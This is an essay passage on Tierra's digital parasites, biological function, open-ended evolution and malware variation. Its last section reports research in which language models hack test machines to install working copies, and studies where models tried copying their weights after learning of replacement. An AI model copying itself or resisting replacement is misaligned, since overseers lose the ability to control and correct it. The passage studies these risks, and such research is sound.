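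In the parasite's code, the next working instruction after the CALL is DIVIDE, which is useful only if the copy is finished and the instruction pointer has come back. Ray arranged the ancestor this way because he expected his own copy procedure to return. The first parasite arose from the ancestor by a single flipped bit and inherited the arrangement, which at that point reflected only Ray's expectation. Later parasites have it partly because parasites that lost control of their processors stopped leaving copies of themselves.

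Philosophers of biology would treat this as a question of function, a word with two common meanings. On one account, a part's function is the effect for which selection has preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants. On the other account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to something the whole can do now, regardless of history.

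The two accounts disagree about the first 0045aaa. Its CALL already helped it copy itself by reaching a neighbour's code, but selection had so far preserved that CALL only because in its ancestors it reached the program's own copy procedure. Some generations later, selection was preserving it because it reached a neighbour's copy procedure.

### Purpose as a means of prediction

Dennett defends talk of goals on other grounds. He holds that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them. He calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, predicts its moves by assuming that it aims to win, because working through its code would take too long.

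Treating a single Tierra program as if it had a goal gives poor predictions when they go beyond what we can predict from its mechanism. When no host is in range, the parasite 0045aaa repeats the same call until the reaper removes it, though we might expect a program with the goal of reproducing to try something different. We might also expect it to avoid programs that don't return control, but it calls whichever matching template is nearest.

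Describing programs as having goals gives better predictions for populations over many generations. Someone who assumed that Ray's programs were trying to copy themselves quickly would have expected them to speed up, and Ray reports that they did, by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours of real time. But one could predict the same improvement from natural selection without mentioning goals.

Writing about artificial life, Dennett invokes Valentino Braitenberg's law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis: it is much easier to work out what a system will do from machinery you have built than to infer unknown machinery from behaviour. Ray built Tierra's ancestor, so he could predict its behaviour from the code. He didn't build the host 0079aab, which resisted the parasite 0045aaa by some means that he never explained. "It resists 0045aaa" is still a useful description of that program because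 it lets us predict how a new trial will go, whether or not the program has an aim.

### Whether the evolution is real

Another defence is that the adaptations are real because the evolution that produced them is real. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes simulation from instantiation. The data in a simulation of mosquitoes represent mosquitoes, whereas the data in an instantiation do not represent anything else, and Ray regards the patterns in the data as living forms in their own right.

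Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, similarly told Discover, "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." His paper *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) makes a more qualified argument. It holds that a simulation always has some of its target's relevant properties but lacks others, and that the purpose of the comparison determines which properties are relevant. Tierra and Avida therefore simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. An encyclopedia entry, *introduction to digital evolution*, adds that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals, although the two proceed differently.

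Critics of strong artificial life, the view that computers can produce living things and not only models of them, reply that the programs get their lifelike properties from interpretation. Stevan Harnad's *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* accepts that a computational model might predict and explain life completely, but argues that it would still be an "ungrounded symbol system", whose symbols get their meaning from the people who read them, and could no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot. Elliott Sober's *Learning from functionalism* (2010), first published in 1992, similarly points out that a computer that calculates the stress on a bridge is not a bridge.

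Sober's example concerns computers as aids to calculation, and it fits some of the work on parasites. Solving equations for the numbers of hosts and parasites produces only numbers that stand for them. In Tierra, however, when 0045aaa copies itself, another row of memory cells ends up with the same 45 instructions. Unlike a virtual fire, which lacks heat, the copied program has everything that copying requires.

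The effect of an instruction in Tierra does not depend on a reader. Ray's programs would have gone on copying themselves if he had renamed all 32 instructions in the manual, but most would have stopped if he had changed the table that the simulator uses to decode instructions.

Katherine Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, criticizes names like "parasite" and pictures that show Tierra's programs as creatures, because they present the execution of code as the behaviour of independent agents with purposes. Tierra's output consisted of bar graphs showing how many programs there were of each length. People began to describe strategies when they read the code to see how it had changed. A video made for the Santa Fe Institute showed the programs as stylized ants and the reaper as a death's head.

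Hayles is right that words such as a parasite's "expectation" are interpretation, but the numbers in the bar graphs did not depend on them. Parasites would have multiplied near hosts and died out without them even if nobody had read their code. Interpretation matters more in deciding where one program ends and another begins. When a hyperparasite takes over a parasite's processor, it takes part of the parasite if the processor counts as part of the program, but only a resource the parasite was using if the parasite is just its code, as Hayles says of Tierra's programs.

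The philosopher Eric Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, asks what kind of thing a living program would be, and considers four answers:

- It might be a pattern of pure information. But patterns don't change, while organisms grow and die. And if the pattern of a program were alive, every elephant would come with a second, purely informational elephant.
- It might be an electronic process. That also produces two elephants, the five-ton animal and its metabolism.
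- It might live in a virtual world separate from ours. Olson compares this to believing that Tolkien created a planet with real hobbits on it when he wrote his novel.
- It might be a physical object inside the computer, made of bits of metal and silicon. Olson finds this strange but the most defensible answer.

Olson argues that defenders of computer-generated life have not said clearly what they think they have created, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the idea is absurd. Ray's position in 1995 partly avoids this problem. He had stopped trying to settle whether a system is alive and asked only whether it contains a genuine instance of some property unique to life, such as evolution. He had changed his mind about definitions after considering a hypothetical machine that could join the debate about life as an equal. It would neither replicate nor evolve, yet he felt he could not deny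 that the process in it was alive.

A program's parts can also have functions even if the program isn't alive. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that the proteins in a virus's coat have a function. On the first account above, function depends on a history of copying, variation and selection, which Tierra's programs have.

### Testing what a part does

Experimenters can test claims about function more directly in digital systems than in animals. They can disable an instruction, trace or rerun a program's ancestry, or move the program to a soup without hosts. They still have to run the program to see what happens. LaBar and colleagues explain that one generally cannot tell from an Avida program's code whether it will replicate. They compare this to the halting problem, where the only general way to find out whether a program stops is to run it. Many of the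 random programs they tested divided, but into two programs that did not work.

Lenski's group disabled instructions in Avida by replacing them with blanks. Tierra has no neutral blank, because a do-nothing instruction placed next to a template lengthens the template and can break a jump that the experimenter did not mean to change.

Here is how these tests apply to the parasite's missing copy procedure:

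| Program | Alone in the soup | With ancestors nearby | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0045aaa | no copies | copies itself, 463 instructions each time | Ray's trials and the code |
| 0045aaa with its CALL disabled | no copies | no working copies | the code |
| 0045aaa with the 35 missing instructions restored and the flipped bit in cell 42 reversed | copies itself, 813 instructions each time | the same | this is the ancestor |

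Of the two tests, only running the parasite in a soup without hosts shows that it depends on other programs. Disabling its CALL shows that it needs that instruction, but the ancestor needs its own CALL just as much.

The parasite lost its copy procedure through an error that changed how the parent measured itself, not in order to copy itself faster. Selection played no part in the loss, but it can explain why the shortened program then spread. If the program spread because it copied faster, its advantage should disappear when Tierra gives each program processor time in proportion to its size. The parasite executes 10.3 instructions per cell copied and the ancestor 10.2, so the parasite would then need about 1 per cent more turns per copy, and it would still need a host within reach. Ray doesn't report this comparison.

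The hyperparasite 0080gai is harder to test because its two changes depend on each other. The jump that replaces RET skips the instructions that restore the registers, so disabling only the repeated measurement would make the program fail even in a soup without parasites. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the measurement has nothing to do with parasites. A fairer test would compare 0080gai with a version that has the ancestor's RET and closing jump, in soups with and without parasites. If 0080gai did better only when parasites were present, its advantage would come from capturing their processors.

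Even that would not explain how the design first spread, because the jump also saves a few instructions when there are no parasites. To explain it, one would have to trace the lineage and rerun it without parasites. Tierra made the tracing possible by recording each saved genotype's immediate ancestor, along with the instructions and errors in its first two reproductions. Ray does not report such an experiment.

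### What Ray's design contributed

Ray says that he wrote no specific evolutionary potential into the ancestor and did not program the interactions between programs. One can object that he supplied the result anyway, by building a system in which parasites were easy to produce. The list of his contributions is long:

| Ray's choice | What it made possible | What happens under a different choice |
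|---|---|---|
| Programs may execute a neighbour's code | a parasite can run a host's copy procedure | in Avida, where memory is private, parasites of this kind cannot arise |
| The ancestor's copy procedure is a separate block that the main program calls | a program can lack the block and keep everything else | the parasite 0045aaa cannot live on the evolved 0022abn, which has no such block |
| The templates for the copy procedure and the program's end are one bit apart | one flipped bit shortens the offspring to 45 instructions | at least two changes would be necessary |
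| A program measures itself before copying | its offspring can have a different length | in BFF, where every string has 64 bytes, losing code saves no copying |
| Every program gets the same slice of time | a shorter program makes more copies | slices in proportion to size remove the advantage |
| Memory is limited and a reaper frees it | faster copiers displace slower ones | with unlimited room, slower copiers would not disappear |

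Some of these choices were linked. The ancestor has to search about 59 cells ahead to find its own end, and a parasite directly in front of a host has to search 57 cells ahead to find the host's copy procedure. Any search limit that lets the ancestor measure itself therefore also lets such a parasite reproduce, unless the limit differs between instructions.

Ray acknowledged much of this. He wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions between programs are possible, such as those between parasite and host. In his 1995 essay he went further and suggested that the rules fix the whole set of programs that can survive, much as an equation fixes the shape of the Mandelbrot set. No run produces every program in that set. Which ones appear depends on the ancestor, on chance, and on which other programs are already there, because some can live only where others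 do.

A system can therefore allow a behaviour that its designer did not specify. The designers of Avida's parasites specified parasitism by writing the rule for entering a host and setting the share of processor time that a parasite takes. Ray wrote no such rule for Tierra, and his language has no instruction for parasitism. Tierra's parasites arose from general rules about memory, searching and time, which also applied to the ancestor.

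The objection still has some force, because the parasite was so close to the code that Ray wrote. Ray's laptop could have run each of the ancestor's 400 one-bit variants beside an unaltered ancestor for 4,000 instructions in about eight minutes, and one of them would have produced the parasite, 0045aaa. Testing all 79,800 pairs of bit flips would have taken a little over a day, and could have found a hyperparasite if two flips are enough to produce one, as the ancestor's listing suggests. Ray didn't specify these programs, but someone looking for them could have found them before the first run.

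### Emergence and the observer's model

Ray used Peter Cariani's definition of emergence to explain what his system added. Cariani defined emergence relative to a model, meaning what an observer expects a system to do. Something has emerged when the system changes so that the model no longer describes it. According to Hayles, Ray left his first run going overnight and thought he would be lucky to find a program one or two instructions longer or shorter than the ancestor. In the morning he found many kinds of program, including parasites. By Cariani's test, something had emerged relative to what Ray expected, but it would not have emerged for an observer who had already tried the 400 variants.

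Cariani distinguishes three kinds of emergence, and Ray finds all of them in Tierra:

- Syntactic emergence is a change in the computation. Any program that modifies itself can show it.
- Semantic emergence is a change in how a system's symbols relate to the world, which for Tierra means the soup. Ray's example is the programs that calculated their length from a template in their middle.
- Pragmatic emergence is a change in the criteria by which selection works. Ray thinks it is the hardest to achieve.

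Ray uses algae as an example to explain pragmatic emergence. Before any animal or alga ate other algae, the successful algae were those that converted sunlight into new cells most efficiently. Once some organisms began to engulf others, success also depended on catching and digesting other cells or avoiding capture. Similarly, the ancestor's success depended only on copying itself efficiently. After parasites appeared, success also depended on exploiting other programs and resisting exploitation.

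The programs that left the most copies always became the most common, but the traits that helped a program do so changed. Ray attributes this to implicit fitness, since the programs copy themselves and the simulator does not select which ones to copy.

Ray also quotes Cariani's remark that devices of this kind "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their criteria may come to differ from ours. Tierra's 72etq, for example, doubled its processor time under a setting that Ray had meant to be neutral, so any purpose the doubling served was not his.

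### How goal-directed the strategies are

Goal-directed behaviour is usually persistent, meaning that the system keeps working towards a result after a disturbance, and flexible, meaning that it can reach the result by other means when circumstances change. In the fullest sense, the system also represents the result and acts on the difference between it and the present state.

The closest thing to a represented goal in Tierra is the counter in the ancestor's copying loop, which runs down to zero. It represents only a finished block of a certain length, not offspring or survival, and Ray wrote the counter himself.

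The parasite 0045aaa uses the same kind of counter on its own processor. It is persistent because it calls again after a failed call, and slightly flexible because it can use a copy procedure at any address within the search limit, in either direction. But Tierra's simulated machine does this search for every program. If a host changes one bit of the template that marks its copy procedure, the parasite has no other way to find it.

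Capture by the hyperparasite 0080gai shows that the persistent copying has little to do with the parasite. After capture, the parasite's processor copies the hyperparasite as steadily as it had copied the parasite. The hyperparasite isn't flexible either. Its instructions are the same whichever processor runs them, and none of them distinguishes a parasite's processor from its own.

Programs that copy only in groups, such as 0061acg, have no other way to copy themselves if the program in front of them is the wrong kind. The cheater 0027aab depends just as much on its position. Both designs benefit the programs that have them, which is enough to give the designs a function, but neither program adjusts to its surroundings. The resistant host 0079aab might, but nobody knows how its resistance works.

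The programs that evaded Ofria's test in Avida come closer to flexibility, because their behaviour depended on the numbers they read. But an input can affect a program's behaviour without representing why that behaviour is advantageous. These programs would presumably have stopped copying themselves whenever they read the same numbers, even outside the test.

Avida hosts that had evolved with parasites more often had mutants that switched tasks in one step, which can make the hosts look more flexible than they are. Infected hosts did not change their own tasks when the parasites arrived. Some of their offspring happened to perform a different task, and those offspring survived.

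## What stops the evolution: exhausted novelty and fragile code

In a 1991 paper, Ray described evolution in Tierra as open-ended, meaning that it would keep producing new adaptations indefinitely. But in *Evolution of Complexity*, an article from around the turn of the millennium, he reported that Tierra has a long period of rich adaptation and then "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community of programs arguably becomes more complex before that point, but the individual programs generally do not.

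Programs in ordinary machine code rarely evolve far enough to run out of novelty, because almost any random change breaks them. The same fragility affects computer viruses and worms, which are self-copying programs written in such code.

### Tierra's long runs

Ray's longest runs used the size-neutral setting and executed up to 2.86 billion instructions. Programs stayed near the ancestor's length for a long time, then suddenly grew to several times that length.

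After the jump, one or two program lengths would dominate for a long time, and then for a while no length would. In the most chaotic of these intervals, many programs could reproduce, but none produced offspring of even its own length. Eventually programs of a few lengths, which copied themselves accurately, took over again. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that species stay much the same for long periods and change quickly in between.

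Two populations died out, both shortly after the dominant length had risen from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the mutation rate where it was, so the longer programs were much more likely to pass on an error. A rough calculation from his usual copying error rates gives the share of copies without any error:

| Program length | One error per 2,500 instructions copied | One error per 1,000 |
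|---|---|---|
| 80 | 97% | 92% |
| 400 | 85% | 67% |
| 700 | 76% | 50% |
| 1,400 | 57% | 25% |

Ray's tests of different mutation rates found that populations became unstable when half the programs mutated in each generation. At the higher error rate, copying errors alone bring programs of 700 instructions to that level. One of the two populations ended with a few programs that could still reproduce but had sterile offspring. Ray thought the genomes may have "melted". A third population died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate.

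Ray could have avoided these deaths by lowering the rate as the programs grew. The long periods without change are harder to explain.

### Measuring novelty

Judging whether a run still produces anything new by reading its programs is slow and subjective. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard therefore proposed a statistic that they called evolutionary activity, which Bedau and Packard (1992) introduced in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*. The idea is that a useful innovation persists. In the version they later used for comparisons, every kind of organism has a counter that goes up by one for each time step in which that kind exists. A "kind" is a genotype in a simulation and a family of species in the fossil record. Four numbers follow from the counters:

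```
diversity            =  number of kinds that exist now
cumulative activity  =  sum of their counters
mean activity        =  cumulative activity / diversity
new activity         =  sum of the counters that lie in a chosen
                        narrow band / diversity
```

The band covers the ages at which survival begins to count as evidence of an advantage. Suppose three genotypes have counters of 900, 400 and 200, and the band runs from 350 to 450. Then diversity is 3, cumulative activity is 1,500, mean activity is 500, and new activity is 400/3, or about 133.

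Age alone can mislead, because if mutation were switched off, a single genotype would persist forever and its counter would rise without limit, although nothing new had happened. Bedau and Packard's group corrects for this with a "neutral shadow", a second run with the same timing of births and deaths and the same mutation rate, but in which individuals reproduce and die at random. The group treats only activity above the shadow's level as a sign of adaptation.

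*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) sorted the results into three classes. Its artificial example was Echo, a system by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and exchange genetic material.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates or little interaction |
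| 2, bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3, unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record since the Cambrian period |

The group did not score Tierra in either of its comparisons. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) measured Evita, a system similar to Tierra in which programs cannot run each other's code. Programs in Evita became faster at copying themselves at the start, and most of the rest of the run was random drift among equally good variants. In a second model, simple agents that searched a grid for food made at least three major improvements and then settled into the same kind of drift. The group conjectured that Tierra would give the same result, and in 1998 it suspected that no existing artificial system belonged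 in class 3.

The evidence for the conjecture about Tierra is indirect. Bedau and his colleagues thought that life on Earth keeps innovating because organisms create new ways of living for other organisms, and they deliberately chose two models without such interactions. Tierra does have them, since its parasites create openings for hyperparasites, and hyperparasites for cheaters. Echo is a better comparison because its agents also interact, and its diversity still stayed bounded. Ray's own assessment of Tierra also supports the conjecture.

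The test also has weaknesses. Under the formal definition, class 3 requires diversity to keep rising roughly in proportion to time. A soup of 60,000 cells can hold at most 2,727 programs of 22 instructions, the shortest self-replicator Ray found, so no soup of fixed size could pass indefinitely. Bedau's group was confident that simply enlarging its models would not change the shape of their curves, but said this needed testing. More recent rocks supply more fossils, which exaggerates the rise in diversity in the fossil record. The counters track only the kinds of thing the researcher chose to count, so they would register an entirely new kind of organization only indirectly.

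Researchers later built toy models that meet the definition of class 3 but do nothing resembling the history of life. Unbounded activity is therefore not sufficient for open-ended evolution, though it may be necessary.

### Tierra's missing neutral mutations

A neutral mutation leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. Many theorists think such mutations help evolution, because a population can drift through variants that behave alike until it reaches a variant that is one mutation away from an improvement. This would produce long quiet periods broken by sudden changes, much like those in Ray's runs. The mathematician Russell Standish knew that many possible changes to Tierra's programs are neutral, so he was surprised to find few neutral mutations in the programs' family trees.

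Standish, in *Tierra's missing neutrality*, recorded every genotype in three sets of data, each covering about a billion instructions and only one source of mutation. The smallest set had 69,139 genotypes and the largest 198,982. He put programs together in pairs and treated two genotypes as equivalent if they produced the same outcomes against a reference set of programs. He then compared two shares:

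```
neutrality excess  =  share of the actual offspring that are neutral
                      ----------------------------------------------
                      share of the possible one-step changes
                      that are neutral
```

The excess is the share of a program's actual mutant offspring that are neutral, divided by the share of possible changes to it that are neutral. If 5% of the offspring and 10% of the possible changes are neutral, the excess is 0.5. A value of 1 means that neutral changes turn up as often as chance predicts. With copying errors as the only source of mutation, Standish found an excess of about 1.3 when he counted all offspring, and he could not explain it. When he counted only offspring that went on to reproduce, the excess fell well below 1.

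His explanation is that parasites multiply until few hosts are within reach. A neutral variant of a parasite starts as a single program with many competitors and no advantage in finding a host, so it often dies without copying itself. To test this, he simulated 100 RNA-like hosts and parasites competing for space. The parasites copied themselves twice as fast as the hosts but needed a host next to them. Neutral variants were rarer than expected among the parasites under a wide range of settings.

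The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism works, but not that it operates in Tierra. Standish does not report a more direct test, which would be to run Tierra with parasites blocked and see whether neutral variants become more common. If he is right, parasites can slow the search for novelty in their own lineages, even though they push hosts towards harder tasks in Avida. He suggests that crowded, stable communities in general innovate less than disturbed ones, which might help explain the bursts of new species after mass extinctions.

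### Networked Tierra

Ray proposed overcoming stasis with a richer environment. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes a plan to run Tierra on many connected computers and set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He thought the richest evolution on Earth had followed the step from single cells to bodies with specialized cells. The software equivalent was a program with several threads, which are instruction pointers that run the same program at once and can execute different parts of it.

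The network offered more memory, but Ray did not expect size alone to prevent stasis. He thought the network's uneven conditions mattered more. Tierra ran in the background on each machine and slept while its user was active, so the available processor time varied by machine and by hour. Programs could gather data about other machines and send their offspring to the most favourable one.

The hand-written program that started these runs had ten threads. Two of them each copied half of the program. The other eight each collected data from a different machine and together chose the best machine. Ray counted two threads as the same type if they executed the same instructions, so the program began with two types. His measure of success was whether a third type evolved.

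Evolution did produce a third type, when the eight data-collecting threads split into two groups with different tasks. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) gives a natural history of the evolved programs. Ray called the result a first indication that the network could produce the kind of increase in complexity he wanted. But he had written the first division of labour himself, and one additional type is far short of a Cambrian explosion. He acknowledged that nobody knew the potential of digital evolution, which might come within a few orders of magnitude of organic evolution or fall ten orders of magnitude short.

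### Whether novelty can continue

Instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, which suggested to Ray in 1991 that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity". This inference is weak. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* proved that the ability to carry out any computation doesn't even guarantee replicators, so it can hardly guarantee that they keep improving.

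*Creativity in Evolution* (2001) instead attributes the problem to designers theorizing about individuals, especially how they copy themselves, while saying little about how to build the environment or how individuals should interact. It accepts that some systems are open-ended in the limited sense that new, successful individuals keep appearing.

Experiments since then have shown more about how evolution starts than about how to keep it going. Replicators now arise easily from random code. However, the Z80 soup of 2026 gave programs only a fixed list of polynomials to solve, and separate runs of the Core War experiments that year drifted towards similar behaviour. Neither result shows whether a richer system would also run out of novelty. Researchers would also need a better test to agree on an answer, because toy models can pass the existing one.

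### Why ordinary code breaks

Tierra's programs evolved as far as they did partly because Ray had designed their language for evolution. Most personal computers run x86 code, in which an instruction can occupy anywhere from one to fifteen bytes and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. If a random change alters the length of one instruction, the processor starts reading the next in the wrong place and may misread a whole stretch of code. Jumps give their targets as numeric distances, and most wrong distances lead to code that makes no sense at that point.

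Tierra avoids these problems with instructions of equal length, no numeric fields and jumps that search for patterns. According to *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), x86 code tolerates only a fraction of one per cent of random changes, whereas languages designed for artificial life tolerate from several to tens of per cent. The paper also reports that evolution works best when between 10 and 40 per cent of mutations are neutral.

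The difference grows with each change an improvement requires. Suppose an improvement takes three successive changes, and the program must still work after each one. If 30 per cent of changes leave a working program, about one lineage in 37 survives all three. If only half of one per cent do, one lineage in eight million survives.

The machine code of real processors can evolve under favourable conditions. The Z80 soup's programs were only 32 bytes long, and the x86 experiment in *Taking the redpill* had almost no natural selection. An ordinary program has thousands of bytes or more, and many of them must be right for it to work.

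### Why Ray used a simulated computer

Ray gave three reasons for not running his programs directly on a real machine. The most urgent was that evolution might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. He also didn't want to tie the experiment to hardware that would soon be obsolete. Finally, real machine code might be too brittle to support much evolution. He noted that this would make the other two reasons irrelevant.

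Programs in Tierra's language cannot run on any real processor. *Containment*, a part of Ray's 1995 plans for the network, describes them as only data on a real machine, like the numbers in a spreadsheet. The simulation software, which does not evolve, would handle all communication between machines, and Ray planned hard limits on the traffic each program could generate. The computer manufacturer Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

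The same document compares Tierra to electronic mail, which carries messages from people who are "beyond control" without harming the network, because the messages are only data. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because whether something is only data depends on the programs that will read it. A mailed document is data to the mail program, but it may contain code that the recipient's word processor will run. Only Tierra itself read Tierra's programs, so the argument for containment holds as long as the simulation software has no flaws that let data escape its control.

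### Viruses, worms and accidental variation

A computer virus copies itself into other programs or documents, and a worm spreads from computer to computer on its own. Both kinds of malware, or harmful software, replicate, and antivirus programs remove some variants more readily than others, so replication and selection, two of the three conditions for evolution, are largely in place. The third condition, variation, is the weakest. More than 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007 alone, and as far as Iliopoulos and his colleagues knew, people created all of them.

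Some viruses do vary automatically, by changing the appearance of their code with every copy. Their behaviour stays the same, so a defence that recognizes the behaviour works against all the copies. A change in appearance can help a copy survive a scanner that looks for particular code, so Iliopoulos and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such variation gives selection nothing to act on. But these changes don't build on one another or produce new abilities.

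There are a few cases of unplanned variation:

- **Copying errors in macro viruses.** A macro is a small program stored in a document. An error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted macro viruses and created thousands of variants. Many still worked, because the original viruses contained code for coping with errors and needed only a single copying command to stay intact.
- **A damaged copy of CIH.** CIH was a virus that infected Windows 95 programs. Random damage to an inessential part of its code produced a variant that still copied itself and that most scanners missed.
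- **Merged macros.** When two macro viruses infected the same document, their code could combine, both with each other and with the document's harmless macros.
- **A virus carried by worms.** The virus Pinfi infected worms and so reached new computers with them. Security products did not always recognize an infected worm, which helped both to survive.

The corrupted macro viruses come closest to the evolution seen in Tierra. Nobody had written these variants, they passed on their changes, and some could escape removal where the original would not. Like the Z80 soup's most robust replicators, they had few essential parts, so most damage did them no harm. Pinfi does not fit the definition of a parasite used for Tierra because it could copy itself without worms, though its use of them resembles parasitism. Iliopoulos and colleagues give no figures for how much longer any of these variants survived,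 and none acquired a complex new ability.

### Whether malware could evolve

In a 2008 conference paper later published as *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami, who helped create Avida, and Péter Ször, who worked for the antivirus company Symantec, argued that self-evolving malware had not yet appeared but was more feasible than most experts thought. They agreed that random changes to machine code would almost never lead to new functions, but proposed that variation could come from recombining whole pieces of working code, which is far more likely to produce a program that runs. They predicted that defences based on recognizing behaviour would then quickly become ineffective.

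They call this a theoretical proof, but it is an argument by analogy, without experiments. They expect malware to pass through about 31,500 generations within weeks, as many as a population of laboratory bacteria needed to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. Doing so in three weeks would leave less than a minute per generation, which is too short for a copy that must wait for someone to open a document.

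The argument also depends on useful intermediate steps. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite the 2003 Avida experiments, in which EQU evolved within days, but only when simpler tasks also earned rewards. No experimenter rewards malware in this way. Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that complex functions require attainable simpler ones, and think that the software on ordinary computers provides enough of them. They also admit that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that evolving malware might share features by which defenders could recognize it.

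In 2011, *Taking the redpill* still treated evolving malware as a theoretical possibility, but noted that antivirus scanners put malware under the constant selection that the paper's own experiment had lacked. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compared 25 years of malware history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions change. Smith attributed the changes to shifts in the computing environment, competition among malware and the response of antivirus software. This pattern could appear without malware mutating by itself, if people wrote the new versions and the environment determined which ones spread.

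Language models offer a source of variation that neither Ray nor Iliopoulos and his colleagues considered. In the 2026 Core War experiments, a model rewrote brittle Redcode programs successfully often enough for selection to improve them, although outside software did the selecting.

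## What the results show about AI systems that copy themselves

Tierra's parasites arose in a system where programs copied themselves, offspring inherited changes, memory and processor time were scarce, and any program could run its neighbours' code. Current AI systems have each of these features to some extent, but seldom all together.

Most of the debate concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model with a harness, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A working copy of an agent needs the weights, software to run them, the harness, a prompt (the text that contains the model's instructions), and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

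### How well AI systems can copy themselves

Claims that AI systems had copied themselves date from late 2024. They were based on tests in which the system had direct access to the machine that would hold the copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pan and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and obtained a working copy in 70 per cent of trials.

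In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which separately scores the steps an AI system would need to copy itself, including obtaining computing resources, getting hold of the weights, and installing a copy that keeps running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, since a success rate of 7 per cent per attempt would meet it. The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that these results do not show that a model could complete the whole process under real conditions.

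Air's group at Palisade Research tested the whole process. The researchers instructed each model to break into a test machine and set up a working language model there. Each machine had one easily exploited weakness and no further defences.

| Model | Released or type | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of runs without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
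| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The percentages also exclude refusals. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 per cent of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 7 per cent.

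Some copies made further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of their attacks on new machines at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies from a single prompt, on machines in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the chain.

A population of copies grows only if each copy leaves more than one working successor on average. If 6 per cent of attempts succeed, a copy would need to make at least 17 attempts to reach that average, and better defences would raise that number.

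In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because one of the two studies they examined supported it and the other counted against it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates the rise from 6 to 81 per cent among the Claude models. Uuk and colleagues also point out that the most realistic tests of dangerous abilities may never be possible, because responsible researchers would not run them.

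### Copying without instructions

Air and colleagues instructed all the models they tested to make a copy. There is less evidence that models copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep operating.

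*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent has to keep a service balanced while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down to save resources. A human engineer would also start more copies of a service to keep it available, so an agent that makes copies under these conditions may only be trying to complete its assigned task.

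The meaning of such behaviour is also disputed. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, argues that apparent self-preservation in language models is easier to explain as imitation of human behaviour in their training text. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, similarly argues that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story.

Evolution does not depend on why a copy was made. Tierra's programs copied themselves without any wish to survive. If a model copies itself because it is imitating science fiction, the copy has the same weights and will tend to behave the same way in the same situation. That explanation is therefore a good objection to the claim that models want to survive, but not to the claim that they could spread.

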